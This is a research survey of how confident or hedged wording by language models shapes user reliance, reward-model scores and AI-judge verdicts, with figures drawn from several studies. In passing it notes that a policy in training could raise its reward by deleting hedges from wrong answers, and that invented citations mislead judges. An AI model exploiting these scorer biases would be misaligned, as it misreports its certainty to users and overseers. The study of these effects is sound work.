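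The 25 participants relied on Marvin 89% of the time after a strengthener, 86% after a plain opening and 10% after a hedge. Reliance varied more for expressions between certainty and doubt: 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 64% for both "I believe it's" and "I'm fairly certain it's", and 77% for "It's highly likely it's". Developers therefore can't assume that "I believe" will convey a model's doubt, since participants relied on it most of the time.

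In a second version, participants saw Marvin's full answer and learned after each of 50 rounds whether they had decided well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking up the answer. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so always relying on them would score zero overall. The points didn't affect participants' pay. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth to exclude careless participants, so the results may overstate how well people do in general.

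Participants made the right decision 97% of the time when strengtheners always came with correct answers and hedges with wrong ones. Two other groups saw five misleading answers during the first 20 rounds, then 30 rounds in which the markers were reliable again.

| Misleading answers in the first 20 rounds | Right decisions, first 20 rounds | Right decisions, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers with strengtheners | 76% | 86% |
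| Five right answers with hedges | 66% | 98% |

Participants relied on the confident wrong answers 73% of the time. More surprisingly, they did worse than the other group in the last 30 rounds, even though Marvin's wording was completely reliable by then. Participants who had seen misleading hedges recovered fully.

In the last 30 rounds, every confident answer was right and every hedged answer was wrong, so under the scoring rules participants could make a mistake only by looking up a confident answer or trusting a hedged one. Participants who had met overconfident answers relied on 9% of hedged answers, compared with 3% in the control condition. If that 9% also applied to the last 30 rounds, and half the answers there were hedged, trusting hedged answers would account for about a third of the mistakes and unnecessary lookups for the rest. Most of the lasting damage was therefore probably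 a loss of trust in correct confident answers, much as a witness who sounds certain loses credibility after making an error.

A more confident answer is apparently not always more persuasive when people already have an opinion. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes a preregistered experiment with 304 people. A moderately confident tone moved their beliefs towards the AI's position. Low confidence could move them away, and very definitive language could discourage them from changing sides. Their initial beliefs also affected the outcome.

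### The same words in other languages

A hedge may also mean less in a language where speakers hedge more often. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou tested this in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) with bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 per language pair. Each participant saw 30 questions in English and 30 in their other language, again with only the opening words of the AI's reply. Because the same people answered in both languages, differences between groups of people can't explain why they relied on the AI more in one language than in the other.

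The researchers also asked GPT-4o multiple-choice questions in each language, told it to express its confidence, and measured how often its most confident answers were wrong. To estimate the risk that a person would rely on a confident wrong answer, they multiplied this error rate by how often people relied on answers containing strengtheners.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
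| People relied on strengtheners | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o's answers with strengtheners were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Estimated risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

Japanese speakers also relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. This makes sense because 59% of the markers GPT-4o produced in Japanese were hedges, which matches how Japanese speakers write and talk. If most answers contain a hedge, hedges can't help a reader decide which answers to check. Making a model hedge more often may do little to protect Japanese readers.

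The estimated risk in Japanese is 1.57 times the risk in English. Readers' greater reliance accounts for a factor of 1.19 and the model's higher error rate for a factor of 1.32, so the error rate contributes more to the difference. The estimate is rough because it combines reliance on geography answers with errors on exam-style questions from many subjects. It also assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often, which would be true only if they couldn't tell the two apart.

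The level of reliance also varies across studies. People relied on answers with English strengtheners 66% of the time in this study and 89% in the first Marvin game. The tasks were almost the same, but the participants and exact phrases were different.

### Misplaced hedges

People rely less on an answer that contains a hedge, but this improves their decisions only if the hedges appear mostly on wrong answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found that first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" made users less confident in an AI's answers and less willing to act on them, while impersonal hedges had no significant effect. In later work, *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) reports that first-person hedges made users' own answers more accurate, whereas Poelitz and colleagues report no gain.

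The puzzle experiment shows how much the placement of hedges matters. Besides the two groups already mentioned, a third saw the Worker's original messages with a precise description of the piece it had chosen. For a fourth group, the researchers kept these descriptions and added hedges to about half of the moves they knew were wrong. For a fifth, they placed the hedges wherever the Worker's own estimates, obtained separately, showed high uncertainty.

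Participants accepted 34% of the wrong moves that the researchers hedged, down from 59% when they saw descriptions alone. Acceptance of correct moves fell from 79% to 74%, which could be due to chance. Participants also accepted fewer of the wrong moves that had no hedge, 37% instead of 51%, so the hedges may have made them more careful in general.

No deployed model could place hedges this well, because doing so requires knowing the right answer. When the hedges followed the Worker's own uncertainty, 29 of the 42 hedged moves (69%) were wrong. The Worker was wrong about 64% of the time overall, so hedging at random would have done almost as well. Acceptance of the hedged correct moves fell from 87% to 49%, while acceptance of the hedged wrong moves fell only from 57% to 41%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

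The next table shows acceptance across all moves for the five groups. The last two columns estimate how often participants would decide well, by accepting a correct move or questioning a wrong one. The first estimate uses the Worker's actual accuracy in the experiment, about 36%. The second is for a hypothetical Worker that is right 90% of the time, assuming that people would accept correct and wrong moves at the same rates as in the experiment.

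| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves | Good decisions, Worker 36% accurate | Good decisions, Worker 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 79% | 78% | 42% | 73% |
| Descriptions | 79% | 57% | 56% | 75% |
| Descriptions, hedges on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67% | 73% |
| Descriptions, hedges from the Worker's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54% | 59% |
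| Original messages and the board | 65% | 30% | 68% | 65% |

Descriptions alone greatly improved decisions, although participants thought the Worker sounded just as confident as before. A description makes checking easier because it gives the Helper something to compare with the request. Well-placed hedges improved decisions further, to about the level of the group that could see the board.

Badly placed hedges did little harm overall in the experiment because the Worker was wrong so often that it made sense for people to be suspicious of all its answers. If the Worker were 90% accurate, badly placed hedges would lower the share of good decisions from 75% to 59%. People might learn to trust such a Worker more and ignore some of its hedges, which would reduce the harm, but they would then also be more likely to ignore a hedge on one of its few wrong moves.

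## How reward models score confident and hedged answers

Raters in the preference data chose hedged answers only slightly less often than plain ones, but a reward model trained on such choices can penalise hedges much more heavily. Researchers have measured the penalty by scoring opening phrases alone, by adding a confidence number to an answer, and by putting a hedge before an answer. Reward models usually gave the more doubtful version a lower score. When the hedge came before the answer, three of five models scored a hedged right answer below a plain wrong one more than half the time.

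### How a hedge gets a score of its own

A real reward model computes its score with a large network, but a version with only two features shows how a hedge can outweigh the truth. Suppose that the score is

r = 1.0 × correct − 1.2 × hedged

where each feature is 1 if the answer has it and 0 if it doesn't. The Bradley–Terry formula then predicts how often raters would choose the first answer in each pair.

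| Pair | Score gap | First answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Plain right vs plain wrong | 1.0 | 73% |
| Hedged right vs hedged wrong | 1.0 | 73% |
| Plain right vs hedged wrong | 2.2 | 90% |
| Hedged right vs plain wrong | −0.2 | 45% |
| Hedged wrong vs plain wrong | −1.2 | 23% |

This model scores the right answer higher whenever both answers have the same tone. But its penalty for hedging is larger than its bonus for correctness, so the correct answer "maybe Port Vila" scores lower than a flat "Luganville". An average over mixed pairs can hide this. Across the four pairs that contain a right and a wrong answer, the right one wins 70% of the time, only three points less than it would without any hedging penalty.

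A hedging penalty of 1.2 would be justified only if raters chose the plain version 77% of the time when two answers differed only in the hedge. The choices Zhou and colleagues counted imply a penalty of only 0.1 or 0.2. Even at 0.2, the hedged right answer would still beat the plain wrong one 69% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) mathematically analyses the similar case of answers that agree with the user. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the bias in the learned score simply reflects the bias in the raters' choices.

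Real reward models have limited data and knowledge, and either limit can enlarge the penalty. A marker's weight depends mainly on how consistently one side wins in pairs where little else differs, and much less on how common those pairs are. If the plain version wins nine times out of ten, the best-fitting penalty is ln 9, or about 2.2, even if such pairs are a tiny part of the dataset. If it wins every time, no finite penalty fits best, and the weight keeps growing until training stops. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) used a small number of such pairs to create a formatting bias, which it then tried to remove. In addition to a base dataset of 71,600 pairs, the training data included roughly 500 pairs (0.7%) in which a text in bold beat the identical text without bold, and another 1.4% in which a list beat a version without one.

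A hedge can also take the blame for errors that the reward model can't recognise. Imagine raters who ignore tone and choose the right answer 73% of the time, and suppose that models hedge as often on right and wrong answers as in Sadi and colleagues' experiment. When only one answer in a pair is hedged, the other is right about 73% of the time. The unhedged answer therefore wins about 61% of these comparisons:

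0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27 ≈ 0.61

A reward model that has no information about the subject will fit these ratings with a hedge penalty of about 0.4, even though no rater cared about hedging. A model that could identify every right answer would need no penalty. So weaker reward models should penalise hedges more, other things being equal. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traced similar biases, such as a preference for long or list-formatted answers, to differences between the chosen and rejected answers in the training data of widely used reward models.

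### Openings without an answer

Zhou and colleagues tested the OpenAssistant reward model whose training data they had counted. They paired questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with replies that consisted only of an opening, such as "I think it's", and named no city. They scored 183 such pairs, using 30 expressions that language models had often produced. The last column of the table gives the reliance figures from their first game with Marvin, in which people also saw only the opening.

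| Opening | Average score | People relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | 86% |
| With a strengthener | 0.82 | 89% |
| With a hedge | −1.86 | 10% |

If these scores were predictions of raters' choices, plain openings would beat hedged ones 99.7% of the time, which is far more one-sided than anything in the training data. The model also did not reward certainty itself. It scored plain openings 3.2 points higher than strengtheners, although people relied on the two about equally. That gap was larger than the one between strengtheners and hedges.

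Some of the differences in score may have little to do with confidence. "I'm certain it's" doesn't answer a question, whatever its tone, and raters rarely see replies that stop there, so the reward model had little relevant training data. Plain openings are also shorter, which may affect their scores. Comparing strengtheners with hedges is safer because both add a phrase, and the gap of 2.7 between them is evidence that the model penalizes doubt. But the replies didn't name a city, so none of them was right or wrong, and the scores can't show whether hedging affects them more than correctness does.

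### The same answer with a different number

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added confidence scores to otherwise unchanged answers from RewardBench, a set of questions that each come with a better (chosen) and a worse (rejected) answer. They added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10, then attached a line such as "Confidence: 2" to each answer. They drew low scores at random from 0 to 3 and high scores from 7 to 10, and compared four conditions.

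| What the model compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Chosen and rejected answers, no numbers | Usually favoured the chosen answer |
| Chosen answer with a low number, rejected answer with a high one | Favoured the rejected answer much more often than before |
| Chosen answer with a high or a low number | Favoured the high number |
| Rejected answer with a high or a low number | Favoured the high number |

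The main test used ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO, a language model. Tulu-2-DPO was trained directly on preference pairs, so its probabilities can serve as scores. The result also held, to varying degrees, for other reward models.

The rule is that a reward model should favour the higher confidence score if and only if the answer is correct. However, a rejected answer isn't necessarily wrong. In one example, the rejected answer to "How do I detail a car?" sensibly recommends washing, vacuuming, polishing and waxing, and it isn't obvious that it deserves a confidence of 2. Leng and colleagues recognised this problem when they later built training data, and left out maths pairs whose two answers probably reached the same result.

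The last two conditions also can't show how much the number matters. A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so the higher-scoring answer always wins, whether it leads by 0.01 or by 5. When two answers are identical apart from the number, even a tiny preference for high numbers would decide every comparison. The second condition is more informative because the answers also differ in quality, and the number still changed many of the outcomes.

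When Leng and colleagues ran the test without the instruction to state confidence, the preference for high numbers weakened, so the effect depends partly on context. They note that preference datasets generally don't contain requests for a confidence number, so reward models probably didn't learn this preference from such examples. It may come from the way people write about confidence in words, or from the many texts in which a higher rating means something better.

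### A hedge before a right or wrong answer

Fein and colleagues used questions with known answers, so they could compare how much hedging lowered an answer's score with how much being correct raised it. Every plain answer read "The answer is …", and every hedged one read "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …". The roughly 27,000 test questions came from four collections: grade-school maths (GSM8K), academic subjects (MMLU), general knowledge (PlausibleQA) and a mixture of reasoning tasks (BigBench).

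They tested five reward models. Three were Skywork models, trained by the same method on different language models, and one of these, Skywork-Llama-8B, led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The fourth came from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth was the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used. The penalty in the table is the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, when the right answer is hedged and the wrong one isn't. The other columns are averages over the four collections. The plain-answer column was calculated by adding the penalty to the accuracy for hedged right answers.

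| Reward model | Penalty | Plain right beats plain wrong | Hedged right beats plain wrong | Hedged wrong beats plain wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 9.4 | 50% | 40% | 34% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 59% | 28% | 5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 76% | 53% | 13% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 75% | 52% | 26% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 73% | 46% | 5% |

The average penalty is 22.6 points. The top model on the benchmark falls from 73% to 46%, almost the same drop as in the worked example, and the two best models in the fourth column do little better than chance. A developer who picks the top model on a leaderboard could therefore get one that usually scores a plainly stated wrong answer above a hedged right one. The effect was especially strong in maths, where the hedged right answer scored higher between 25% and 47% of the time, depending on the model.

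The last column shows that all five models, on average, preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same wrong answer with a hedge. The only exception in an individual collection was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, which preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time. It still preferred a hedged right answer to a plain wrong one 77.7% of the time, which is close to the ordering that Fein and colleagues recommend. On grade-school maths, the same model preferred the hedged wrong answer only 5.6% of the time, and the hedged right answer to the plain wrong one only 35.1% of the time. A single average per model does not show how much its results vary between collections.

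Among the four newer models, the smallest and least accurate had the largest penalty. This is consistent with the idea that a reward model relies on tone when it can't identify the right answer, although four models are too few to establish a pattern. The OpenAssistant model doesn't fit this explanation, because it did no better than guessing on plain answers but had the smallest penalty. If the explanation were right, hedging should have decided nearly all of its comparisons.

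### Results that do not carry over

Later work tends to combine these findings. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites the results for added numbers and hedged answers together as evidence that reward models treat expressed confidence as a sign of quality. This summary is fair, but a model's result on one test poorly predicts its result on another.

The OpenAssistant model is the clearest case because two groups tested it. When given only the openings of answers, it scored plain text almost six points above hedged text. When given complete answers, it preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer about a third of the time, which would be very unlikely if hedging always lowered the score by six points. The results may differ because the openings stopped before naming a city. The groups may also have run the model differently, since Fein and colleagues report average scores of about 0.51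 for both good and bad answers on RewardBench 2, while Zhou and colleagues' averages ranged from −1.86 to 4.03.

Fein and colleagues also ran a test much like Leng and colleagues', but used the labels "low", "medium" and "high" instead of numbers because some reward models favoured particular numbers. For each question, they recorded whether the model gave the right answer the top score and which label it favoured on that answer. Ideally, a model would favour "high" when it gave the right answer the top score and a lower label when it didn't. The correlation between these two results would be 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship.

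| Reward model | Correlation of label with correctness | Penalty for a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 27.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 23.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 30.6 |
| OpenAssistant | 0.00 | 9.4 |

Skywork-Llama-8B, the benchmark leader, did best with labels and second worst with hedges. The OpenAssistant model had the smallest hedge penalty, but it can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and its choice of label was unrelated to whether it recognised the answer. A developer who ran only one of these tests would pick a model that does poorly on the other.

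One plausible reason for the mismatch is that hedges are much closer than labels to what raters reacted to in the training data, because a hedge is part of the ordinary prose before an answer, while a label follows the answer in a fixed format. Another is that the label tests compare a high number with a low one, while the hedge tests compare a hedge with no marker. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists a preference for assertive language and a reaction to cautious language as separate biases. Zhou and colleagues' results support this distinction, because the OpenAssistant model scored both strengtheners and hedges lower than plain text.

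None of the three tests used the full range of tones in complete answers. Leng and colleagues tested no verbal markers, and Fein and colleagues tested no strengtheners, so it is unclear how a modern reward model would score "I'm certain the capital is Luganville" against the plain version.

### Is it the doubt or the wording?

Fein and colleagues used a single hedge, and few assistants answer a primary-school sum with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 540". If the phrase is rare in a reward model's training data, a low score might reflect its strangeness rather than its meaning. There is some reason for this concern, because Fein and colleagues also found that reward models' scores vary slightly with how closely a text resembles the style of particular language models. The correlations were about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 for some models.

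The hedge also makes the answer seven words longer, but that probably explains little of a penalty above 20 points. In a separate test on maths solutions, the four newer models were less accurate when the right answer was wordy. Skywork-Qwen-8B, for instance, fell from 85% to 71%. But the wordy solutions in that test averaged 477 words, compared with 171 for the concise ones.

If an equally long confident phrase, such as "I'm absolutely sure, and I know the answer is …", lowered scores as much as the hedge, the reward models would be reacting to the extra phrase rather than the doubt. Without that comparison, the best evidence that the doubt matters is indirect. Leng and colleagues ended both versions of an answer with a numerical confidence line, so neither had an unusual phrase that the other lacked, and the reward models still favoured the confident one. Fein and colleagues used this one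 hedge to build a correction for the hedge penalty. The correction also made the models favour more doubtful answers among ordinary texts, so the phrase evidently has something in common with natural expressions of doubt.

### When a lower score is reasonable

Hedging on an easy question is a defect, so a rater may reasonably prefer the plain answer. Someone who is "not entirely sure" that 3 × 180 is 540 either can't do simple arithmetic or is wasting the reader's time. Fein and colleagues' ordering allows a plain right answer to score above a hedged right answer, provided that the hedged one doesn't score below a wrong answer.

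The four newer reward models usually penalised hedging even when their own scores gave reason for doubt about the right answer. Fein and colleagues split the questions by whether the model had ranked the plain answers correctly. When it had, these models scored the plain right answer above the hedged one 85% to 100% of the time. When the model had instead scored a wrong answer above the right one, the plain right answer still beat its hedged version 79% to 100% of the time, except that the AllenAI model's figure on PlausibleQA was 23.5%. These rates show how often the plain answer scored higher but not by how much, so the penalty could still have been smaller on hard questions.

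A more serious defence is that hedges carry real information. On Sadi and colleagues' figures, someone who sees one hedged and one unhedged answer should let tone change their choice only if they were less than about 73% sure to begin with. Imagine a scorer that follows this rule, and whose certainty about which plain answer is right is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. With two plain answers, it picks the right one 75% of the time. If the right answer then carries a hedge, the scorer abandons it whenever it was less than 73% sure:

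P(picks the hedged right answer) = 1 − 0.73² ≈ 47%

That is a penalty of 28 points, as large as those of the newer reward models, so a scorer can use the evidence sensibly and still penalize hedging heavily. This scorer would also give a hedged wrong answer a lower score than the same answer without the hedge, because it estimates only whether an answer is true and gives no credit for warning the reader.

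This defence of penalising hedges has limits. Sadi and colleagues' figures come from five models answering one set of questions, and a hedge may be weaker evidence of error with other models or questions. Fein and colleagues added the same hedge to right and wrong answers, so in their test it was no evidence of error, though a reward model had no way to detect that. Most importantly, penalising hedges makes sense only when the writer's hedges don't depend on the score. A policy in training can get a higher score by deleting "I'm not entirely sure" and leaving the wrong answer unchanged.

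## How AI judges score confident and hedged answers

An AI judge has two possible advantages over a reward model, because developers can put the correct answer in its prompt and tell it to ignore tone. Neither measure eliminated the effect of tone on some judges tested in 2024. Even with the correct answer in its prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o rejected 7% of correct answers when they were stated plainly and 26% when they included a hedge. Judges tested in 2026 do much better, but mostly on questions they can answer without being given the correct answer.

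### Marking with the answer in view

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* tests AI judges on a benchmark called EMBER, whose first part has 2,000 answers to factual questions. GPT-4 and the search assistant New Bing wrote the answers, and people had already marked each one right or wrong. GPT-4o made two more versions of each answer, one with a strengthener and one with a hedge. The researchers drew these markers from the 20 strengtheners and 20 hedges that language models use most, in proportion to how often models use each one. The judge was given the question, a reference answer and one version, and had to mark that version correct or incorrect.

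The table shows how often five judges gave the right verdict on GPT-4's answers, of which 844 were correct and 156 wrong.

| Judge | Correct, plain | Correct, strengthener | Correct, hedge | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
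| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

Four of the five judges rejected more answers, both correct and wrong, when the answers were hedged. This made them more accurate on wrong answers and less accurate on correct ones. Because most of the 1,000 answers were correct, overall accuracy fell, from 91% to 76% for GPT-4o and from 87% to 54% for Llama-3-8B.

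GPT-4-turbo was the exception, becoming slightly more lenient towards GPT-4's hedged answers and hardly changing on New Bing's. The researchers conclude that more capable judges are more robust. The two Llama models fit that pattern, but the three OpenAI models don't, because GPT-4o was the most capable of them and lost the most.

The choice of hedges may explain some of the losses. About a fifth of the hedges were "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "I don't know" or "seems unlikely", which a strict marker could read as declining to answer or even as denying what follows. But the wording can't explain all of the losses, because GPT-4o lost only 6.6 points on New Bing's correct answers with the same mix of hedges, and people who marked a sample with the reference answers in view were almost unaffected.

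### Choosing between two answers

The second part of EMBER has 823 instructions, each with one correct and one incorrect response, and no reference answer. The judge has to pick the correct response. The researchers tested all nine combinations of plain, strengthened and hedged wording across the two responses, and ran each pair in both orders.

GPT-4o chose correctly 93.3% of the time when both responses were plain, 88.3% when only the correct one had a hedge, and 96.2% when only the incorrect one did. For Llama-3-8B the figures were 77.0%, 46.8% and 94.1%. Strengtheners such as "very confidently" also lowered accuracy when only the correct response had one, but by less (to 90.9% for GPT-4o). All five judges favoured plain statements over strengtheners and strengtheners over hedges. The OpenAssistant reward model ranked openings without an answer in the same order. The five judges were therefore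 more likely to choose a wrong answer when it was stated plainly than when it included "very confidently".

EMBER also reports a verdict switch rate, the percentage of verdicts that change in either direction when markers are added. It measures a judge's sensitivity to markers, not its bias. When both responses were hedged, Llama-3-8B changed 22.1% of its verdicts, but its accuracy barely moved because 10.1% went from right to wrong and 12.0% from wrong to right. When only the correct response was hedged, it changed 30.8%, nearly all from right to wrong, which indicates a bias against hedges.

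Two changes to the prompt reduced the problem without removing it. One was a sentence warning that epistemic markers "may be deceiving", and the other was an instruction to reason before giving a verdict.

In a final test, Llama-3-70B judged responses from two OpenAI models and preferred the stronger model's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's responses, the judge preferred them only 22.8% of the time, so a developer relying on it would have ranked the weaker model first. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that drop is a penalty of about 1.6 for a hedge, compared with the 0.1 or 0.2 implied by raters' choices in the preference data. Not every changed verdict was a mistake, because, unlike in the main benchmark, both responses to an instruction could be correct, or neither.

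### When the worse answer sounds surer

Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested more recent judges with JudgeBiasBench. For its assertiveness test, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 500 pairs of answers from a dataset of human preferences so that the better answer in each pair sounded less sure and the worse one more sure. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the rewritten answers, and the researchers kept the 351 pairs where it agreed with the original human choice.

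This filter removes pairs whose quality changed in the rewriting. It also removes any pair in which the new tone misled Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong judge. Removing those pairs probably lowers the measured bias, particularly for judges that tend to make the same mistakes as Gemini.

The benchmark's bias sensitivity rate (BSR) is the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong after the rewrite. Among judges that give their verdicts as text, the rate ranged from 5.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 68.4% for Prometheus-7B, a model trained specifically to judge. Among the seven reward models, it ranged from 6.3% to 28.1%.

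More accurate judges usually had a lower BSR. Across all 18 judges, the correlation between BSR and accuracy on the unaltered pairs was about −0.66. But Selene-1-Mini, another specialised judge, and a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B had very different BSRs, 43.8% and 20.6%, even though both were right on 80.1% of the unaltered pairs. Three of the four specialised judges had a higher BSR than any general-purpose model. Zhou and colleagues suggest that specialised training may teach judges to rely on superficial features.

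They also say that reasoning makes judges more robust, but the evidence for assertiveness is mixed. Two of the three reasoning models they name, o4-mini (10.3%) and DeepSeek-R1 (11.6%), had higher rates than Kimi K2 (9.0%), which is not among the three.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had one of the best results, a BSR of 6.3%, which is hard to reconcile with the tests of reward models. It is probably the same model that Fein and colleagues tested as Skywork-Llama-8B, whose accuracy fell by 27 points when the right answer was hedged. The most likely reason for the difference is that Fein and colleagues' answers were single sentences that gave the model little else to judge by, whereas answers in JudgeBiasBench come from ordinary conversations and differ in many other ways, so a hedge has less influence.

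### How many of the flips are noise

If the flips were only noise, they would be about as common in both directions. Zhou and colleagues count both kinds, but as totals across all the biases they test, such as length and flattery. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 384 flips went from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right. For Prometheus, the totals were 1,251 and 352.

These totals allow a rough estimate for assertiveness alone. Claude misjudged 727 unaltered pairs in the whole benchmark, and 291 of those verdicts, or 40%, became right after the change. It misjudged about 45 of the 351 assertiveness pairs, so at the same rate about 18 of those verdicts would have become right. The table gives the same estimate for six judges.

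| Judge | BSR for assertiveness | Right-to-wrong flips | Estimated wrong-to-right flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% | 18 | 18 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B (reward model) | 6.3% | 19 | 23 |
| o4-mini | 10.3% | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% | 36 | 12 |
| Selene-1-Mini | 43.8% | 123 | 11 |
| Prometheus-7B | 68.4% | 154 | 29 |

Noise explains little of the result for the specialised judges, but it could explain all of it for Claude and the Skywork model, since their estimated flips in the two directions are about equal.

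However, the estimate probably subtracts too much. The researchers kept only pairs that Gemini 2.5 Pro judged correctly after the rewrite, so the rewritten pairs may be easier than the originals for a judge that resembles Gemini. Some wrong-to-right flips would then come from this selection rather than noise. The flip rate for assertiveness may also differ from the average over all biases. Claude's true bias on these pairs is therefore small, but the data can't show whether it is zero.

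### Training a judge against confident errors

Zhou and colleagues also trained judges to resist these biases. They took ordinary preference pairs and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add a feature such as assertiveness. In one training example, the prompt is "2 plus 2 but spooky" and the rejected answer says the result is "undoubtedly 666". They trained the judge to choose the original answer over the rewritten one. For judges that write out their verdicts, they used reinforcement learning with a reward for choosing correctly. For reward models, they used a contrastive objective that raises the chosen answer's score above the scores of both the ordinary and the rewritten rejected answers.

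The next table compares judges built on Qwen2.5-7B whose training differed only in whether it included the rewritten answers. The results combine all the biases, with no separate figure for assertiveness.

| Judge and training data | BSR | Accuracy on unaltered pairs | Accuracy on altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written verdicts, ordinary data | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| Written verdicts, with rewritten answers | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
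| Reward model, ordinary data | 30.4% | 74.3% | 58.4% |
| Reward model, with rewritten answers | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% |

The training cut the rate by half or more and hardly changed accuracy on the unaltered pairs. The last column is more surprising, because both trained judges were about five points more accurate on the altered pairs than on the unaltered ones. A judge that had learned to ignore these features should be about equally accurate on both.

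The judges may have learned to treat the features as signs of a bad answer. In the training data, GPT-4o added them only to rejected answers, and the worse answer also has the more assertive tone in the benchmark's rewritten pairs. A judge that always chose the less assertive answer would have a BSR of zero, but it would choose wrongly whenever the right answer was the more assertive one. The filter that made the altered pairs easier could also explain part of the difference. Testing the trained judges on pairs in which the better answer sounds more confident would show which explanation is right.

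The judge with written verdicts did best when trained on one rewritten pair for every four ordinary ones. With equal numbers of each, its agreement with the labels on RewardBench fell from 79.7% to 75.2%, and its BSR rose slightly.

### Warning the judge

Prompting needs far fewer resources than training, and *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on stronger models. The test used 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote each incorrect answer with phrases such as "It is definitively established that" and each correct answer with phrases such as "It is possible that". The judge had to pick the correct answer.

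The study compared three ways of prompting the judge. The first gave ordinary instructions, and the second added a warning about confident phrasing. In the third, the judge gave a verdict under the ordinary instructions, analysed whether confident phrasing had influenced it, and then decided again.

| Judge | Correct with ordinary instructions | With a warning | After reviewing its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
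| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% |

Claude made five mistakes out of 500, which left almost no room for improvement. The other two judges made 38 and 36 mistakes, and either method removed about half of them. Feedback from a separate model trained to detect bias slightly lowered the accuracy of both of those judges, perhaps because its training data covered other biases.

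Yin and colleagues don't report accuracy on the same pairs before rewriting, so it is unclear how many mistakes were due to tone. Gemma might have got many of the 36 wrong in any tone. The improvement after a warning suggests that tone caused some of them, but the test has the same weakness as the training in JudgeBiasBench. The confident answer was always wrong, so a judge warned about confident phrasing could score better just by choosing the more hesitant answer. A review prompt that mentioned bias only in general terms would reveal less about which answer was right. Yin and colleagues tried one, but only on Claude, which was already nearly perfect.

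The judges scored lower on a second set of 500 pairs that Yin and colleagues built from TruthfulQA to test another bias. In these pairs, the wrong answers cited invented studies and institutions. With ordinary instructions, Claude chose correctly 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2% and Gemma 51.0%. The questions came from the same benchmark as before, so the judges could presumably have answered most of them correctly, yet Gemma did little better than chance. Like "as any map of Vanuatu shows", an invented citation makes an answer sound sure, but it also adds apparent evidence that the judge cannot check, so a judge that is not misled by "definitively" may still accept a wrong answer with a made-up source.

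### What the judge gives as its reason

Tone can also change a judge's explanation. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five open-weight judges, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, two summaries of the same document. In most of their experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so the judges had no good reason to prefer either one. Their "confidence attack" rewrote one summary to sound more assertive without changing its facts.

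The study compared three procedures. In the direct procedure, the judge gave a verdict and a brief explanation. In the second, it first evaluated accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third, "proof before preference", it wrote notes with quotations on each criterion, could not change them afterwards, and had to base its scores and verdict only on those notes. The table gives the range across the five judges.

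| Measure | Direct verdict | Criteria first | Proof before preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the chance of choosing the surer summary | 4–11 points | 8–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Share of all changes in outcome that favoured it | 0.35–0.65 | 0.90–0.96 | 0.00–0.15 |
| Change in the explanation when the verdict stayed the same (0 to 1) | 0.13–0.18 | 0.22–0.28 | 0.08–0.11 |
| Explanations that echoed the confident tone | 48–67% | 50–70% | 18–26% |

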